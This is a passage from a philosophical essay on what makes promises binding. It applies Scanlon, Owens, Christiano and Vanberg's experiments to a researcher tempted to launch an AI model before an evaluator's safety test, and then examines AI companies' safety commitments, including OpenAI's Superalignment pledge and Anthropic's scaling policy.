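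Wallace and Kolodny, in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), made the best-known version of this objection. As van Roojen quotes it, the argument has four steps, which come to this when applied to Ana's promise:

1. For Principle F to assure Ben that Ana will come, it must first oblige her to come.
2. For it to oblige her, its first condition must be met.
3. For that condition to be met, Ben must first be assured that she will come.
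4. So Ben must first be assured in some other way.

Scanlon had tried to supply the other way. On his account, it is wrong to mislead someone, or try to, about one's intentions when he may rely on them. If Ben believes that Ana takes this seriously, he can infer that she intends to come. Thomsen discusses several critics, including Wallace and Kolodny, who think this gives Ben the wrong kind of assurance. One difficulty is that Ana can honestly intend on Monday to come and then honestly change her mind on Thursday.

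A defender of Principle F might reply that Ben's first expectation need not be very firm. Suppose people carry out 80 per cent of their settled intentions, so Ben can be 80 per cent confident of his lift. If that is enough for Principle F to apply, Ana is obliged to come, and Ben can become more confident because he knows she is obliged. A modest expectation could then grow into real assurance without circularity. But this works only if Ben is confident enough at the start, and he may have asked for a promise because he was not.

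Wallace and Kolodny proposed a mixed view instead. Promising is already a practice, and people have a duty to do their part in useful and just practices, so even without Principle F, Ben has some reason to expect Ana to come. Once he expects it, Principle F adds a second duty, owed to him in particular. Their view keeps Scanlon's explanation of why Ben deserves the apology, but gives up his claim that promising does not depend on a practice.

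van Roojen objects that the mixed view has a regress of its own. If promises bind only once there is a practice, the first people who made promises were under no obligation to keep them. They must have kept them by mistake until enough of them had done so to create a practice. Hume has an answer to this, because on his account people kept their word out of interest before they felt morally obliged to. Wallace and Kolodny could borrow it, although they describe promising as a practice in which people signal that they recognise a moral duty, which is harder to begin from interest alone.

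Van Roojen denies that anything in the original circle has to come first in time. All the conditions of Principle F can be met at the same moment, when Ana promises and Ben believes her. But Ben still needs a good reason for a belief that becomes justified only once he holds it. The belief is not mere wishful thinking, because Ana is obliged to come if he holds it, but she isn't obliged if he doesn't, and then his doubt is justified too. Ben needs something to favour belief over doubt, much as Lewis's two button-pressers did, and what he knows of Ana's intentions and past conduct can do this. That seems enough to show that the circle is harmless among people who know something about each other, though it is less clear that this answer would help two complete strangers at a river.

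Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, also defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity. He thinks the theory has a more serious fault, because it implies that some people cannot make binding promises although they clearly can.

### Promisees who expect nothing, and promisees who have died

One example is a promise from someone whom nobody believes. Scanlon himself describes a "profligate pal" who borrows money and promises to repay it. The lender doesn't expect to see the money again, but accepts the promise because refusing it would humiliate his pal. The pal has not led the lender to expect repayment, so the first condition of Principle F fails.

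The friend might owe the money anyway, because he borrowed it, so an example without a debt is a better test. Suppose he promises to come to the lender's birthday dinner, and the lender, who knows him well, doesn't believe him and doesn't lay a place for him. The friend would still be breaking a promise if he stayed at home. If promises bound people only when they were believed, a promisor could escape his obligations by being unreliable enough, which is surely the wrong result.

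Liberman tries to avoid such cases by deriving the obligation from what a promisor expresses. On her view, promising expresses a resolution, an intention that a person will not abandon out of laziness or because a better offer comes along. The resolution is conditional on the promisee's acceptance, and whoever publicly expresses it takes on the commitments that go with it, whether or not she is sincere or anyone believes her. Liberman thinks that someone who says she promises to attend a friend's show, but adds that she is free to change her plans if she gets a better offer, has not really promised. Her view also rules out Ana's excuse. But Hume had objected that people may drop a resolution without wronging anyone. Liberman therefore has to show that dropping a resolution does wrong someone if it was expressed to a person who accepted it, and she says her argument depends on claims she does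 not fully defend.

Promises to the dying cause less trouble for Scanlon than promises the promisee doesn't believe. The dying man expects the promisor to carry out his wishes, and he wants them carried out as well as wanting to die reassured, so all six conditions can hold when the promisor gives his word. But only the promisee's consent can release the promisor, and the dead can't consent. If the son discovers that his father's instructions would ruin the family business they were meant to save, nobody can release him. Van Roojen suggests adding a clause for cases in which we know that an absent or dead promisee would release the promisor. The son could use this clause only if he had good evidence of what his father would have wanted, not merely because he had thought of a better use for the estate.

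### Authority over the promisor

Margaret Gilbert and Stephen Darwall make the same objection to Scanlon that he made to Rawls. According to *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity*, they argue that Principle F explains why Ana must drive Ben but not why he has the standing to demand it. Van Roojen thinks a duty about the expectations we raise in a particular person is naturally a duty to that person. This may explain why Ben has a complaint, but it doesn't obviously explain why he gets to decide whether Ana drives him.

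Owens makes this authority the whole purpose of promising. He calls Hume and Scanlon information-interest theorists, because they think promises matter chiefly as a source of reliable expectations. He objects that people can supply the same information without promising. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if an acquaintance stays away. He assures you that he won't be there, because his doctor says a vaccine will keep him in bed for 48 hours. If the doctor is wrong, your acquaintance may have to warn you, but he is free to come. If he had promised to stay away, he would not be free to come, even though the doctor's prediction may have been better evidence of his absence than the promise.

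Scanlon can say that a promise gives a firmer expectation than an ordinary statement of intention. Owens replies that a promise sometimes weakens the expectation. A driver who hates feeling obligated may be more likely to give someone a lift if he hasn't promised to. If both people know this and he promises anyway, his promise still binds him, so its force can't come from making the lift more certain.

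Owens concludes that people often want, for its own sake, the right to decide what someone else will do, and that promising exists to give them that right. In his example, a man has promised a friend a lift home and then learns that she is in poor shape and would benefit from the walk. If he had only said that he intended to drive her, he might now reasonably change his mind. Because he promised, the decision is hers. On this view, the case-by-case test fails even when breaking the promise would be better for the promisee.

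The theory explains why the profligate pal is bound by his promise, since he has put himself under the lender's authority whether or not the lender trusts him. But Liberman points out that it has difficulty explaining promises to the dead, who cannot hold authority over anyone. Owens also finds it hard to say what a tobacconist should do if a smoker makes him promise never to sell him cigarettes, whatever the smoker says later, and then demands a packet. The tobacconist could respect the smoker's authority as he exercised it then or as he exercises it now. Owens thinks most people would be baffled too, and counts it in his theory's favour that it explains why.

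Some readers may also doubt that friends who exchange promises want authority over each other. Shiffrin agrees that the force of a promise does not depend on a convention, but puts less weight on authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people need the power to bind themselves to have close relationships on terms of equal respect. On either view, Ana would be taking back something she had given Ben. Neither view alone determines how serious an emergency must be before she may do so.

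### What promisors do in the laboratory

Why people keep promises is a different question from what makes promises binding. People may care about having given their word, or only dislike disappointing someone who expects something from them. These motives are hard to separate because a promise usually creates an expectation. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by switching people's partners after they had made their promises.

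He recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, and had them play eight rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, two students exchanged short messages, and the computer then gave one of them a choice. She could keep 14 euros and leave the other student with nothing, or she could choose "Roll", which gave her 10 euros and the other student a 5/6 chance of 12 euros. In 79 per cent of cases, students had promised or declared in their messages that they would choose Roll.

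Before the choice, Vanberg switched the partners in half of the pairs. The student who had to choose knew about the switch and could read the messages that her new partner had received from his original partner. The new partner did not know about the switch, so he expected as much as before. If students only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they should have honoured another student's promise as often as their own.

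Students who had made a promise chose Roll 73 per cent of the time when they were still paired with the person they had promised, but only 54 per cent of the time when their new partner had received the same promise from another student. They thought both groups of partners expected about the same from them. They chose Roll 52 per cent of the time when the new partner had received no promise at all, so another student's promise made almost no difference. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their own word.

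Later experiments gave mixed results. Economists in Italy varied the chance of a switch between 25 and 75 per cent and again found that students cared about their own promises. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) instead varied what promisees could expect, using an unreliable random device, and found that promisors were more generous when the expectations were higher. In a 2019 experiment in Rome with 226 students, only one partner could send a message, and the other decided whether to trust him. This time promisors treated another person's promise much like their own:

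| How often promisors chose Roll | Vanberg, Jena | Rome, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| With the person they had promised | 73% | 74% |
| With someone who had another person's promise | 54% | 70% |
| With someone who had received no promise | 52% | 59% |

Vanberg's students could each promise to Roll if the other did, which made their exchange more like an agreement. That may be why they felt bound to one particular partner, although the games also differed in other ways.

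Scanlon and Owens could both have predicted the difference Vanberg found. Scanlon's theory is about expectations, but Principle F binds a person only to fulfil expectations that she herself has deliberately raised, and the students who switched partners had not raised their new partners' expectations. The Rome result doesn't refute either philosopher, since people may have a motive to honour a promise they have no duty to keep.

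We also learn little from the experiment about people like Ana. Choosing Roll gave the other student 10 euros on average and cost the chooser only 4, so together they could expect 20 euros instead of 14. Anyone who applied the case-by-case test to the money would have chosen Roll whether or not she had promised. The students who broke their promises kept the extra money. To find out how people treat a promise when they could do more good by breaking it, an experimenter would have to let them give the money to a food bank.

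## The argument that AI stakes justify breaking promises, 2016 to 2026

Ana's morning at the food bank would do only slightly more good than driving Ben to the airport. The AI researcher thinks he can do far more good than that. He believes that launching his model before the evaluator has finished testing it would lower the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, an early launch saves

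8,000,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 8,000 expected lives.

If he broke his promise, the evaluator would lose some weeks of work and some of her trust in AI companies. If he could save 8,000 people for certain by spoiling her project, hardly anyone would tell him to keep his word.

This argument can trouble people who aren't consequentialists. Ross thought a promised benefit was *n* times as binding as an equal benefit that nobody had promised. Suppose that finishing the test is worth as much as saving one life, and that *n* is 1,000, which is surely generous. If expected lives count like other lives, the researcher should still launch early, because the 8,000 expected lives saved outweigh a promise worth 1,000. American government agencies also multiply small chances by large numbers when they set safety standards. They generally value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million,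 which would make the early launch worth over $80 billion. People who also count the generations that would never be born get a much larger figure.

### Who defends the argument

People warning against this argument are easier to find than people defending it in print. Act consequentialists who maximize expected value without limit seem committed to it, but the nearest recent defence by someone working on AI supports a weaker claim. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped several of its earlier safety commitments, and Holden Karnofsky, who works there, argued for the change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky thinks binding commitments are a mistake because companies don't know enough to choose them wisely and may regret them later. Godwin objected to promises on much the same ground in 1793. Their objection is a good reason to promise less,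 but it does not show that someone who has already promised is free to change their mind.

Mowshowitz also quotes an observer who noticed that critics of the change tended to talk about duties, while its defenders talked about the greater good. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, replied that both were right. He thought that the company should abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Smart said something similar about giving his dead friend's money to a hospital. He said he would be right to do it, and others might be right to condemn him. The prospect of blame will discourage people from breaking promises for small gains, but it is less likely to stop a man who thinks that 8,000 lives are at stake, since he would be ashamed to put his reputation first.

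### Which way does the risk move?

The researcher has estimated both the size of the change in risk and its direction. If he is wrong about the direction, an early launch raises the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 5.0001 per cent, and he will have broken his promise at a cost of 8,000 expected lives. Suppose he is sure of the size but only 51 per cent confident of the direction. The launch is then worth

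(0.51 × 8,000) − (0.49 × 8,000) = 160 expected lives,

which is still far more than the evaluator loses. If he is 49 per cent confident, launching costs 160 expected lives. Now suppose that breaking the promise does as much harm in itself as one death. He should then launch if his confidence is above 50.00625 per cent. Had he promised nothing, he should have launched if it was above 50 per cent. So his promise affects what he should do only if his confidence falls in the tiny gap between those two figures.

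Nobody can measure such a small change in risk. There is no record of earlier catastrophes of this kind from which to work out a rate, and even someone who could inspect other worlds like ours would have to count the catastrophes in tens of billions of them to tell a rate of 5 per cent from one of 4.9999 per cent. The researcher has to rely on his general opinions about AI, and well-informed people who share his aims hold opposite opinions. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* quotes the writer Scott Alexander on a dispute within the AI safety movement between people who want to help the least irresponsible companies build superintelligent AI before their competitors do and people who want to pause or ban the research. If the researcher changed sides, he might also change his mind about whether an early launch was worth breaking his promise. The evaluator could therefore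 rely on the promise only if his opinions stayed the same until she finished her test.

By the same reasoning, he should break promises that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose he has promised his daughter to attend her school play, but thinks two more hours at his desk would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. That would save 8 lives in expectation, so he stays at his desk, and next year he will probably miss the play again. He could avoid this by ignoring very small chances, as a consequentialist is free to do. But then he would also lose his argument for the early launch, unless he had a reason to ignore a one-in-a-billion chance but not a one-in-a-million chance.

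### How often promisors are wrong

Consequentialists often reply that people who think they have found an exception are usually mistaken. Some invented figures show how much this reply can do. Imagine that promisors are tempted to break 1,000 promises for the sake of some great good, and that only 5 per cent of these breaches would really be beneficial. The promisors are fairly good judges. They approve 90 per cent of the beneficial breaches and only 20 per cent of the rest:

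- Beneficial breaches that they approve: 0.9 × 50 = 45.
- Other breaches that they approve: 0.2 × 950 = 190.

Only 45 of the 235 approved breaches, about 19 per cent, are beneficial, even though these promisors recognise nine out of ten good exceptions. They need not be foolish or greedy to be wrong this often, because good exceptions are rare and there are many more chances to approve a bad one.

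A consequentialist will also ask how much good or harm each breach does. Since 190 ÷ 45 is about 4.2, the breaches do good overall if a beneficial one gains more than 4.2 times what a bad one costs. High stakes can easily meet that condition. If a good breach saves 8,000 expected lives and a bad one does as much harm as 20 deaths, the approved breaches together gain

(45 × 8,000) − (190 × 20) = 356,200 expected lives.

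So the reply from error fails if bad breaches do only the ordinary harm of a broken promise. But if each bad breach costs as much as a good one gains, the result is a loss of

(190 − 45) × 8,000 = 1,160,000 expected lives.

The early launch looks more like this second case. The evaluator is looking for dangers the researcher doesn't know about, and if the researcher is wrong to launch early, it may be because the model has one of them. To break even, he would have to reduce his mistaken approvals from 20 per cent to about 4.7 per cent.

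The risk of error grows when many people can make the same exception. Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, asks why people who want to improve the world should not assassinate bad elected leaders. Part of his answer is that some gun-owner always thinks a given leader's policies are bad, so without a firm rule every leader would face constant attempts. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose that 100 people have each promised to hold back a dangerous model, and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly talking himself into releasing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

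1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = about 87 per cent.

A single release may be enough to cause the harm.

In *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics*, Kulveit gives another reason to follow rules. The results of a single act are often hard to calculate and to check afterwards, but people can more easily see what happens when they apply a rule many times. An AI company can learn from experience whether evaluators find serious faults when they have time to finish, but it will never learn whether one early launch changed the risk of extinction by one in a million.

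Even so, the researcher may say that critics are treating him as a beginner. *Naive consequentialism as a thought-terminating cliche* explains that people use the label "naive consequentialist" for someone who considers the immediate results of an act but ignores its wider effects. As the title suggests, people can use the label to end a discussion without answering the other person. The researcher can add the wider effects to his calculation, but he should then include the effect on people's ability to make agreements.

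### Agreements that nobody could make

Suppose two AI companies could lower the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4 per cent if each spent six more months testing its next model. Neither will wait unless the other does. An agreement to wait would save 80 million expected lives (1 per cent of 8 billion), 10,000 times as many as the researcher's early launch.

But suppose each company reserves the right to launch whenever it calculates that doing so would lower the risk. Each knows that the people at the other company think their own model is safer and would rather release it first. Neither can expect the other to wait six months, so they make no agreement. Hodgson's act utilitarians were in the same position, since none of them could tell from another's promise what that person would do.

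A successful breach saves 8,000 lives in expectation, while failing to reach the agreement loses 80 million. A company that expects to use the case-by-case test only once should therefore not reserve the right to use it if doing so lowers the chance of an agreement by more than 1 in 10,000. This reply does not assume that anyone miscalculates, because the companies would lose the agreement even if all their estimates were correct, since neither could rely on the other's.

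The same difficulty may arise between people and AI systems. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) argues that people and advanced AI systems could make deals that benefit both, so companies need a way to make honest offers that these systems can trust. A company that broke its word for every one-in-a-million gain would find it hard to make a credible offer.

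The comparison between policies matters less if no agreement is possible. Mowshowitz quotes a defender of Anthropic's changes who thought that voluntary slowdowns might have led to a multilateral agreement in 2024, but no longer would. The comparison also doesn't directly show why a company that has already made an agreement shouldn't break it once. If nobody will find out, the breach gains 8,000 expected lives without affecting the 80 million. The promisors in Harrod's town could reason the same way if they knew that theirs was not the 101st breach.

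### Christiano's definition of integrity

In *Taking integrity literally*, a response to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Hoffman observes that consequentialist reasoning often seems to recommend tricking people for the greater good. Christiano wanted to avoid this without giving up consequentialism. His *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013) describes a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best results if the theory recommended it. If the theory recommended that people betray their friends' confidences, their friends would not have confided in them, so it recommends being trustworthy.

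Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, turned this idea into a way of making decisions. He compares the consequences of his options as usual, but pretends that choosing an act makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise to a friend, he includes the bad consequences that would have followed if the friend had known he would break it in these circumstances.

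The researcher would have to imagine that the evaluator knew from the start that he would launch on a one-in-a-million estimate. She might have refused to do the test, or asked for control of the model's files instead of a promise, so he has to count the good her test was likely to do. If the test had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to safety measures that lowered the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, it was worth 8,000 expected lives, as much as the early launch.

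Nothing the researcher does today can change what the evaluator believed last month, so this may seem a strange way to decide. Christiano replies that people base their expectations of someone on his past behavior, his reputation, their experience of similar people, and their reading of his character, all of which depend to some extent on what he is really like.

He also thinks that a low chance of discovery gives a promisor less freedom than one might expect, because people take it as a worse sign when someone cheats in a case where he probably would not be caught. If a breach with a 5 per cent chance of discovery does ten times as much damage to trust, when it comes out, as a breach with a 50 per cent chance, then the expected damage is the same:

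0.05 × 10 = 0.5 × 1.

Part of his argument depends on updateless decision theory, under which people should, roughly, act on the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. Someone who considers only the effects of his present act will sometimes find that the pretence and the real effects support different choices, particularly if he has no reputation and will never meet the promisee again.

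Christiano says that a promise "just gets tallied up like any other cost or benefit", so it can be outweighed. He also notes that the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make them. His method therefore protects a promise only to the extent that other people's trust is valuable. It protects the evaluator well, because a great deal may depend on whether outsiders can trust AI companies. It doesn't protect the researcher's daughter well, because if everyone knew that her father would miss a school play to save 8 expected lives, the harm would fall mainly on her and would be smaller than the loss of 8 lives.

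### Karnofsky's warning and the collapse of FTX

Christiano was writing partly for effective altruists, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can. In September 2022 Karnofsky, who had co-founded two of the movement's best-known organisations, published "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous". He warned that maximizing something people cannot reliably define or measure is dangerous, and recommended moderation. He was fairly reassuring about how well effective altruists were avoiding this danger. Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

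FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the movement's largest donors. FTX's terms of service did not allow it to use customers' deposits for itself, but it used them to prop up his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty herself, testified that he was a utilitarian. According to Fortune (2023), she said he did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that framework.

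In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described to Bankman-Fried a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would go on playing it. Bankman-Fried said he would, with a small caveat. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so ten rounds increase it by about 22 per cent. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. The researcher also lets the size of a prize make up for a very small chance of winning it. Avram Hiller quoted the interview in a comment on Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), a discussion on a website for philosophers. He suggested that classical utilitarians should consider giving up either their neutrality about risk or their refusal to discount tiny probabilities.

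It is less clear that Bankman-Fried misused the deposits because he had calculated that it would do the most good. After the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in messages whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he more or less agreed. Many readers thought he was admitting that he had never cared about effective altruism. Eden Lin, commenting on Justin Weinberg's article at Daily Nous, thought he was disowning only his earlier statement that one should not do unethical things for the greater good. If Lin is right, Bankman-Fried had been hiding his willingness to make exceptions because it would have looked bad. Other commenters read the messages differently, and Weinberg doubted that maximizing utility explained what happened at FTX.

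This disaster shows how much such an exception can harm the cause it was supposed to serve when it goes wrong. Besides the customers' losses, charities lost money they had been counting on, and effective altruists found it harder to get people to trust them. We can't infer from one case how often such exceptions go wrong.

William MacAskill, the philosopher who had persuaded Bankman-Fried to make money in order to give it away, wrote that effective altruists should strongly oppose the reasoning that the ends justify the means, and that anyone who thinks he is the exception is deceiving himself. That is sensible advice for someone handling other people's savings, but it is another reply from error, because it assumes that the person is mistaken. On the invented figures above, 19 per cent of the promisors who thought they were exceptions would be right. Weinberg also asked in Daily Nous how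 a movement with utilitarian origins could claim to oppose such reasoning. He allowed that an effective altruist could consistently accept limits on how she may do good, and that some utilitarians defend ordinary moral rules by their results. But he suspected that the utilitarianism that catches on outside philosophy is much simpler.

Karnofsky concluded that he had been too reassuring. He wanted someone to make a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism", because he didn't think effective altruists would change their values just because other members told them to. That seems right, since someone who accepts the researcher's calculation needs to hear what is wrong with it, not just that his friends disapprove.

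### Exceptions that stay secret

Suppose the researcher quietly gives the model to a few companies that run power grids, so they can defend themselves against attacks, rather than putting it on sale. The evaluator finishes her test, never hears about the other users, and trusts him as much as before.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick's view that some acts are right only if virtually nobody finds out about them. If the researcher's secret is safe, he can apparently save an expected 8,000 lives and keep the benefits of being trusted.

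However, Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to be open in most circumstances. The researcher has such a reason if discovery would wreck an agreement worth 80 million expected lives. A gain of 8,000 lives then justifies the risk only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 10,000, and the chance is higher than that when engineers at several companies share the secret. A utilitarian could therefore believe that secret exceptions are sometimes justified and still tell the researcher not to make this one.

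Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's doctrine "Government House utilitarianism". He was thinking of colonial officials who taught simple rules to the people they governed and privately made exceptions for themselves. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject the officials' belief that they were wiser than the people they ruled, and say that a defender of secret exceptions need not share it. But the researcher seems to share some of it, since he thinks he understands the risks better than the evaluator does and arranges things so that she can't argue with him.

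The evaluator can also read the philosophical arguments for secret exceptions to promises. If she knows that some people at AI companies agree with them, she has less reason to accept a promise from anyone at these companies, including those who would have kept it. She may insist on access to the company's records, which takes time and money and may reveal things the company has good reason to protect.

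In 2023 the podcaster Joe Walker asked Singer whether people could still trust one another if everyone were a consequentialist. In the excerpt reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer concedes that if a utilitarian promises to meet you at noon tomorrow, you can't rely on him to be there, because he might find something more useful to do. But Singer thinks that you would want him to do the more useful thing, since you are a utilitarian too, and that he would presumably ring to explain that he had to drive a sick person to hospital.

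This is a good answer when both people would agree about which act is more useful. It does not help the evaluator. She wants to prevent a catastrophe as much as the researcher does, but she thinks an untested model might cause one. So she can want him to do the most good without wanting him to act on his own opinion of what that is, and if he calls her first, she will tell him to wait.

### What would excuse an early launch?

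None of the views that limit the case-by-case test would let the researcher launch on a private estimate of one in a million. A different emergency might excuse him. Suppose that halfway through the test, attackers start shutting down computers at hospitals and water companies in several countries. Independent engineers have examined the new model and agree that it would probably stop the attackers. Thousands of people will die this week if it doesn't. The evaluator needs another month and refuses to release him from his promise.

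Hume would probably approve of a launch, even though most people can still rely on one another's promises during the attack. His closest example is the opening of granaries in a famine, when everyone can see the danger and a magistrate acts for the public. He would presumably be more comfortable with a launch ordered by the government than with one the researcher decided on alone.

Rawls's defence of extremely severe consequences fits too, because the deaths are likely and close at hand.

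Hooker's disaster clause leads to a similar answer, but it permits only what is necessary to prevent the disaster. If the hospitals and water companies can use the model without its being released to the public, the researcher may give it to them but should still keep it off the market until the test is over.

On Scanlon's theory, the evaluator would have to justify her refusal to each person whose life is in danger, and it is hard to see how she could. The researcher doesn't need to add up their complaints, since any one would be serious enough. But she could reasonably reject an exception that let him act without telling her. She may know from the first half of her test how the model is most likely to fail, and a short conversation might save more lives.

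Many cases will be less clear. The engineers might think there was a 1 in 100 chance of a deadly attack next month, and none of Hume, Rawls, Scanlon or Hooker says whether that is enough to justify breaking the promise. But a month is long enough for the researcher to show his estimate to the evaluator and to experts who would not profit from the launch. If none of them believed it, he would have a good reason to doubt it.

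## Promises made about AI development, 2023 to 2026

The researcher made his promise to one evaluator, who could release him. AI companies more often announce their safety promises to the world, in documents they write themselves. To judge whether a company broke one, we have to work out who the promise was made to, whether the company invited people to rely on it, and what excuses or changes the wording allowed.

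### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to look for ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said at the start of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Further down, OpenAI added that it would do this over four years, that the purpose was to solve superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

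The announcement also advertised jobs, which helps to identify the promisees. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, as writing that 20 per cent of compute "is not a small amount". Any scientist who turned down another job because she expected a fifth of OpenAI's chips to support this work relied on the pledge much as the evaluator relied on the researcher. Members of the public made fewer plans around the pledge, though OpenAI presumably hoped it would reassure them.

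In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. They also said senior staff had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

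These reports are damaging, but they don't show that OpenAI broke the promise as it was worded. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company meant to count the 20 per cent. It might have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If so, OpenAI has until July 2027. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that this was 100,000 chips. On one reading, OpenAI then owed alignment research the use of 20,000 chips, which would be only 2 per cent of its computing power if it later had a million.

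In the summer of 2024 five US senators questioned OpenAI's "fidelity to its public promises", according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims*. In the *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) from the office of Senator Schatz, they asked whether the company planned to honour its 20 per cent commitment, and OpenAI replied that it did. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

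Altman presented this as a restatement, and he was right that OpenAI had never reserved the 20 per cent of compute for one team. But in 2023 the company promised it for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI may count that existing work towards the 20 per cent, it owes less new research than before. This revises the pledge, and none of the scientists who joined because of it had agreed to the change.

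On Scanlon's account, those scientists may already have a complaint. OpenAI deliberately encouraged them to expect a great deal of computing power and, if Kahn's sources are right, repeatedly refused them even modest amounts. Chips delivered in 2027 would arrive three years after their team was disbanded.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Paris AI Summit*, a later statement by the company, calls it the first policy of its kind. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they might be and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a model's release if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had.

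Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to protect its public mission. The first version also made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. This exception was built into the policy, much like Rawls's defence of extremely severe consequences. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. It might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without comparable protections, since its own models would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

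Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and everybody might be less safe. It now promised regular reports on the risks of its models, and separately described the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed.

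Anthropic had revised its policy. Nobody had released it from its commitment, and it did not claim that an emergency excused it from a commitment still in force. If none of its models had reached the point where the old policy required a pause, Anthropic did not break the commitment in the way that Ana breaks her promise by going to the food bank. Anyone who had read the whole policy knew that the board could change it.

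But some people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it to sceptical colleagues, because they understood that it would stop if it had to. Owens's house seller got into difficulty because he forgot to say that he might change his mind. Anthropic did say that it might, though a clause about board approval is a weak warning next to the word "commit". Oliver Habryka thought the company should drop an unworkable policy and still answer for breaking its promises. He has a reasonable case if he means promises to the people who relied on that understanding, but the wording of the policy does not establish a breach.

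Anthropic had made a related promise to other parties in May 2024, when it and fifteen other companies signed commitments at the request of the British and South Korean governments. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Anthropic's board can't rewrite that agreement by a vote, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, so a company can try to change one it finds inconvenient.

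### What departing staff promised OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI also required controversial promises from departing employees, who had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or disclose that they had agreed to this. Kahn reported that employees who refused would forfeit their vested equity (shares they had already earned), and that the company could take back the shares of anyone who signed and then spoke out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

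An employee who signed and later criticised OpenAI could have defended herself better by pointing to how her promise was obtained than by arguing that her criticism did some good. She had promised silence to keep equity that was already hers, so her case is closer to that of Hume's traveller, who makes a promise to a robber, than to that of someone who sells her silence for a fair price. Scanlon's principle does not bind people who promise under objectionable constraint, and by 1971 Rawls required a reasonably fair bargaining position. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" to learn of the provision, but the threat of losing equity could still have kept people quiet.

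OpenAI then gave up most of its claim. According to LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announces safety updates* (2024), it voided the non-disparagement terms in May 2024, along with the provisions that could cancel vested equity. As the promisee, the company had the power to release former employees from their obligation, and once it did, they could speak without having to decide whether the public interest justified it.

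NDTV reported that OpenAI told the senators it would not enforce such agreements, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. A promise not to enforce an agreement is weaker than a release from it. Ben may tell Ana that he won't complain if she stays away, but she may still think that she owes him the lift. The senators had also asked OpenAI to remove other provisions that it could use to punish critics, such as a power to stop them selling their shares. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not fully address their request.

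Confidentiality agreements raise a harder problem, because a company has good reasons to keep secrets. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also asked them not to retaliate against employees who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

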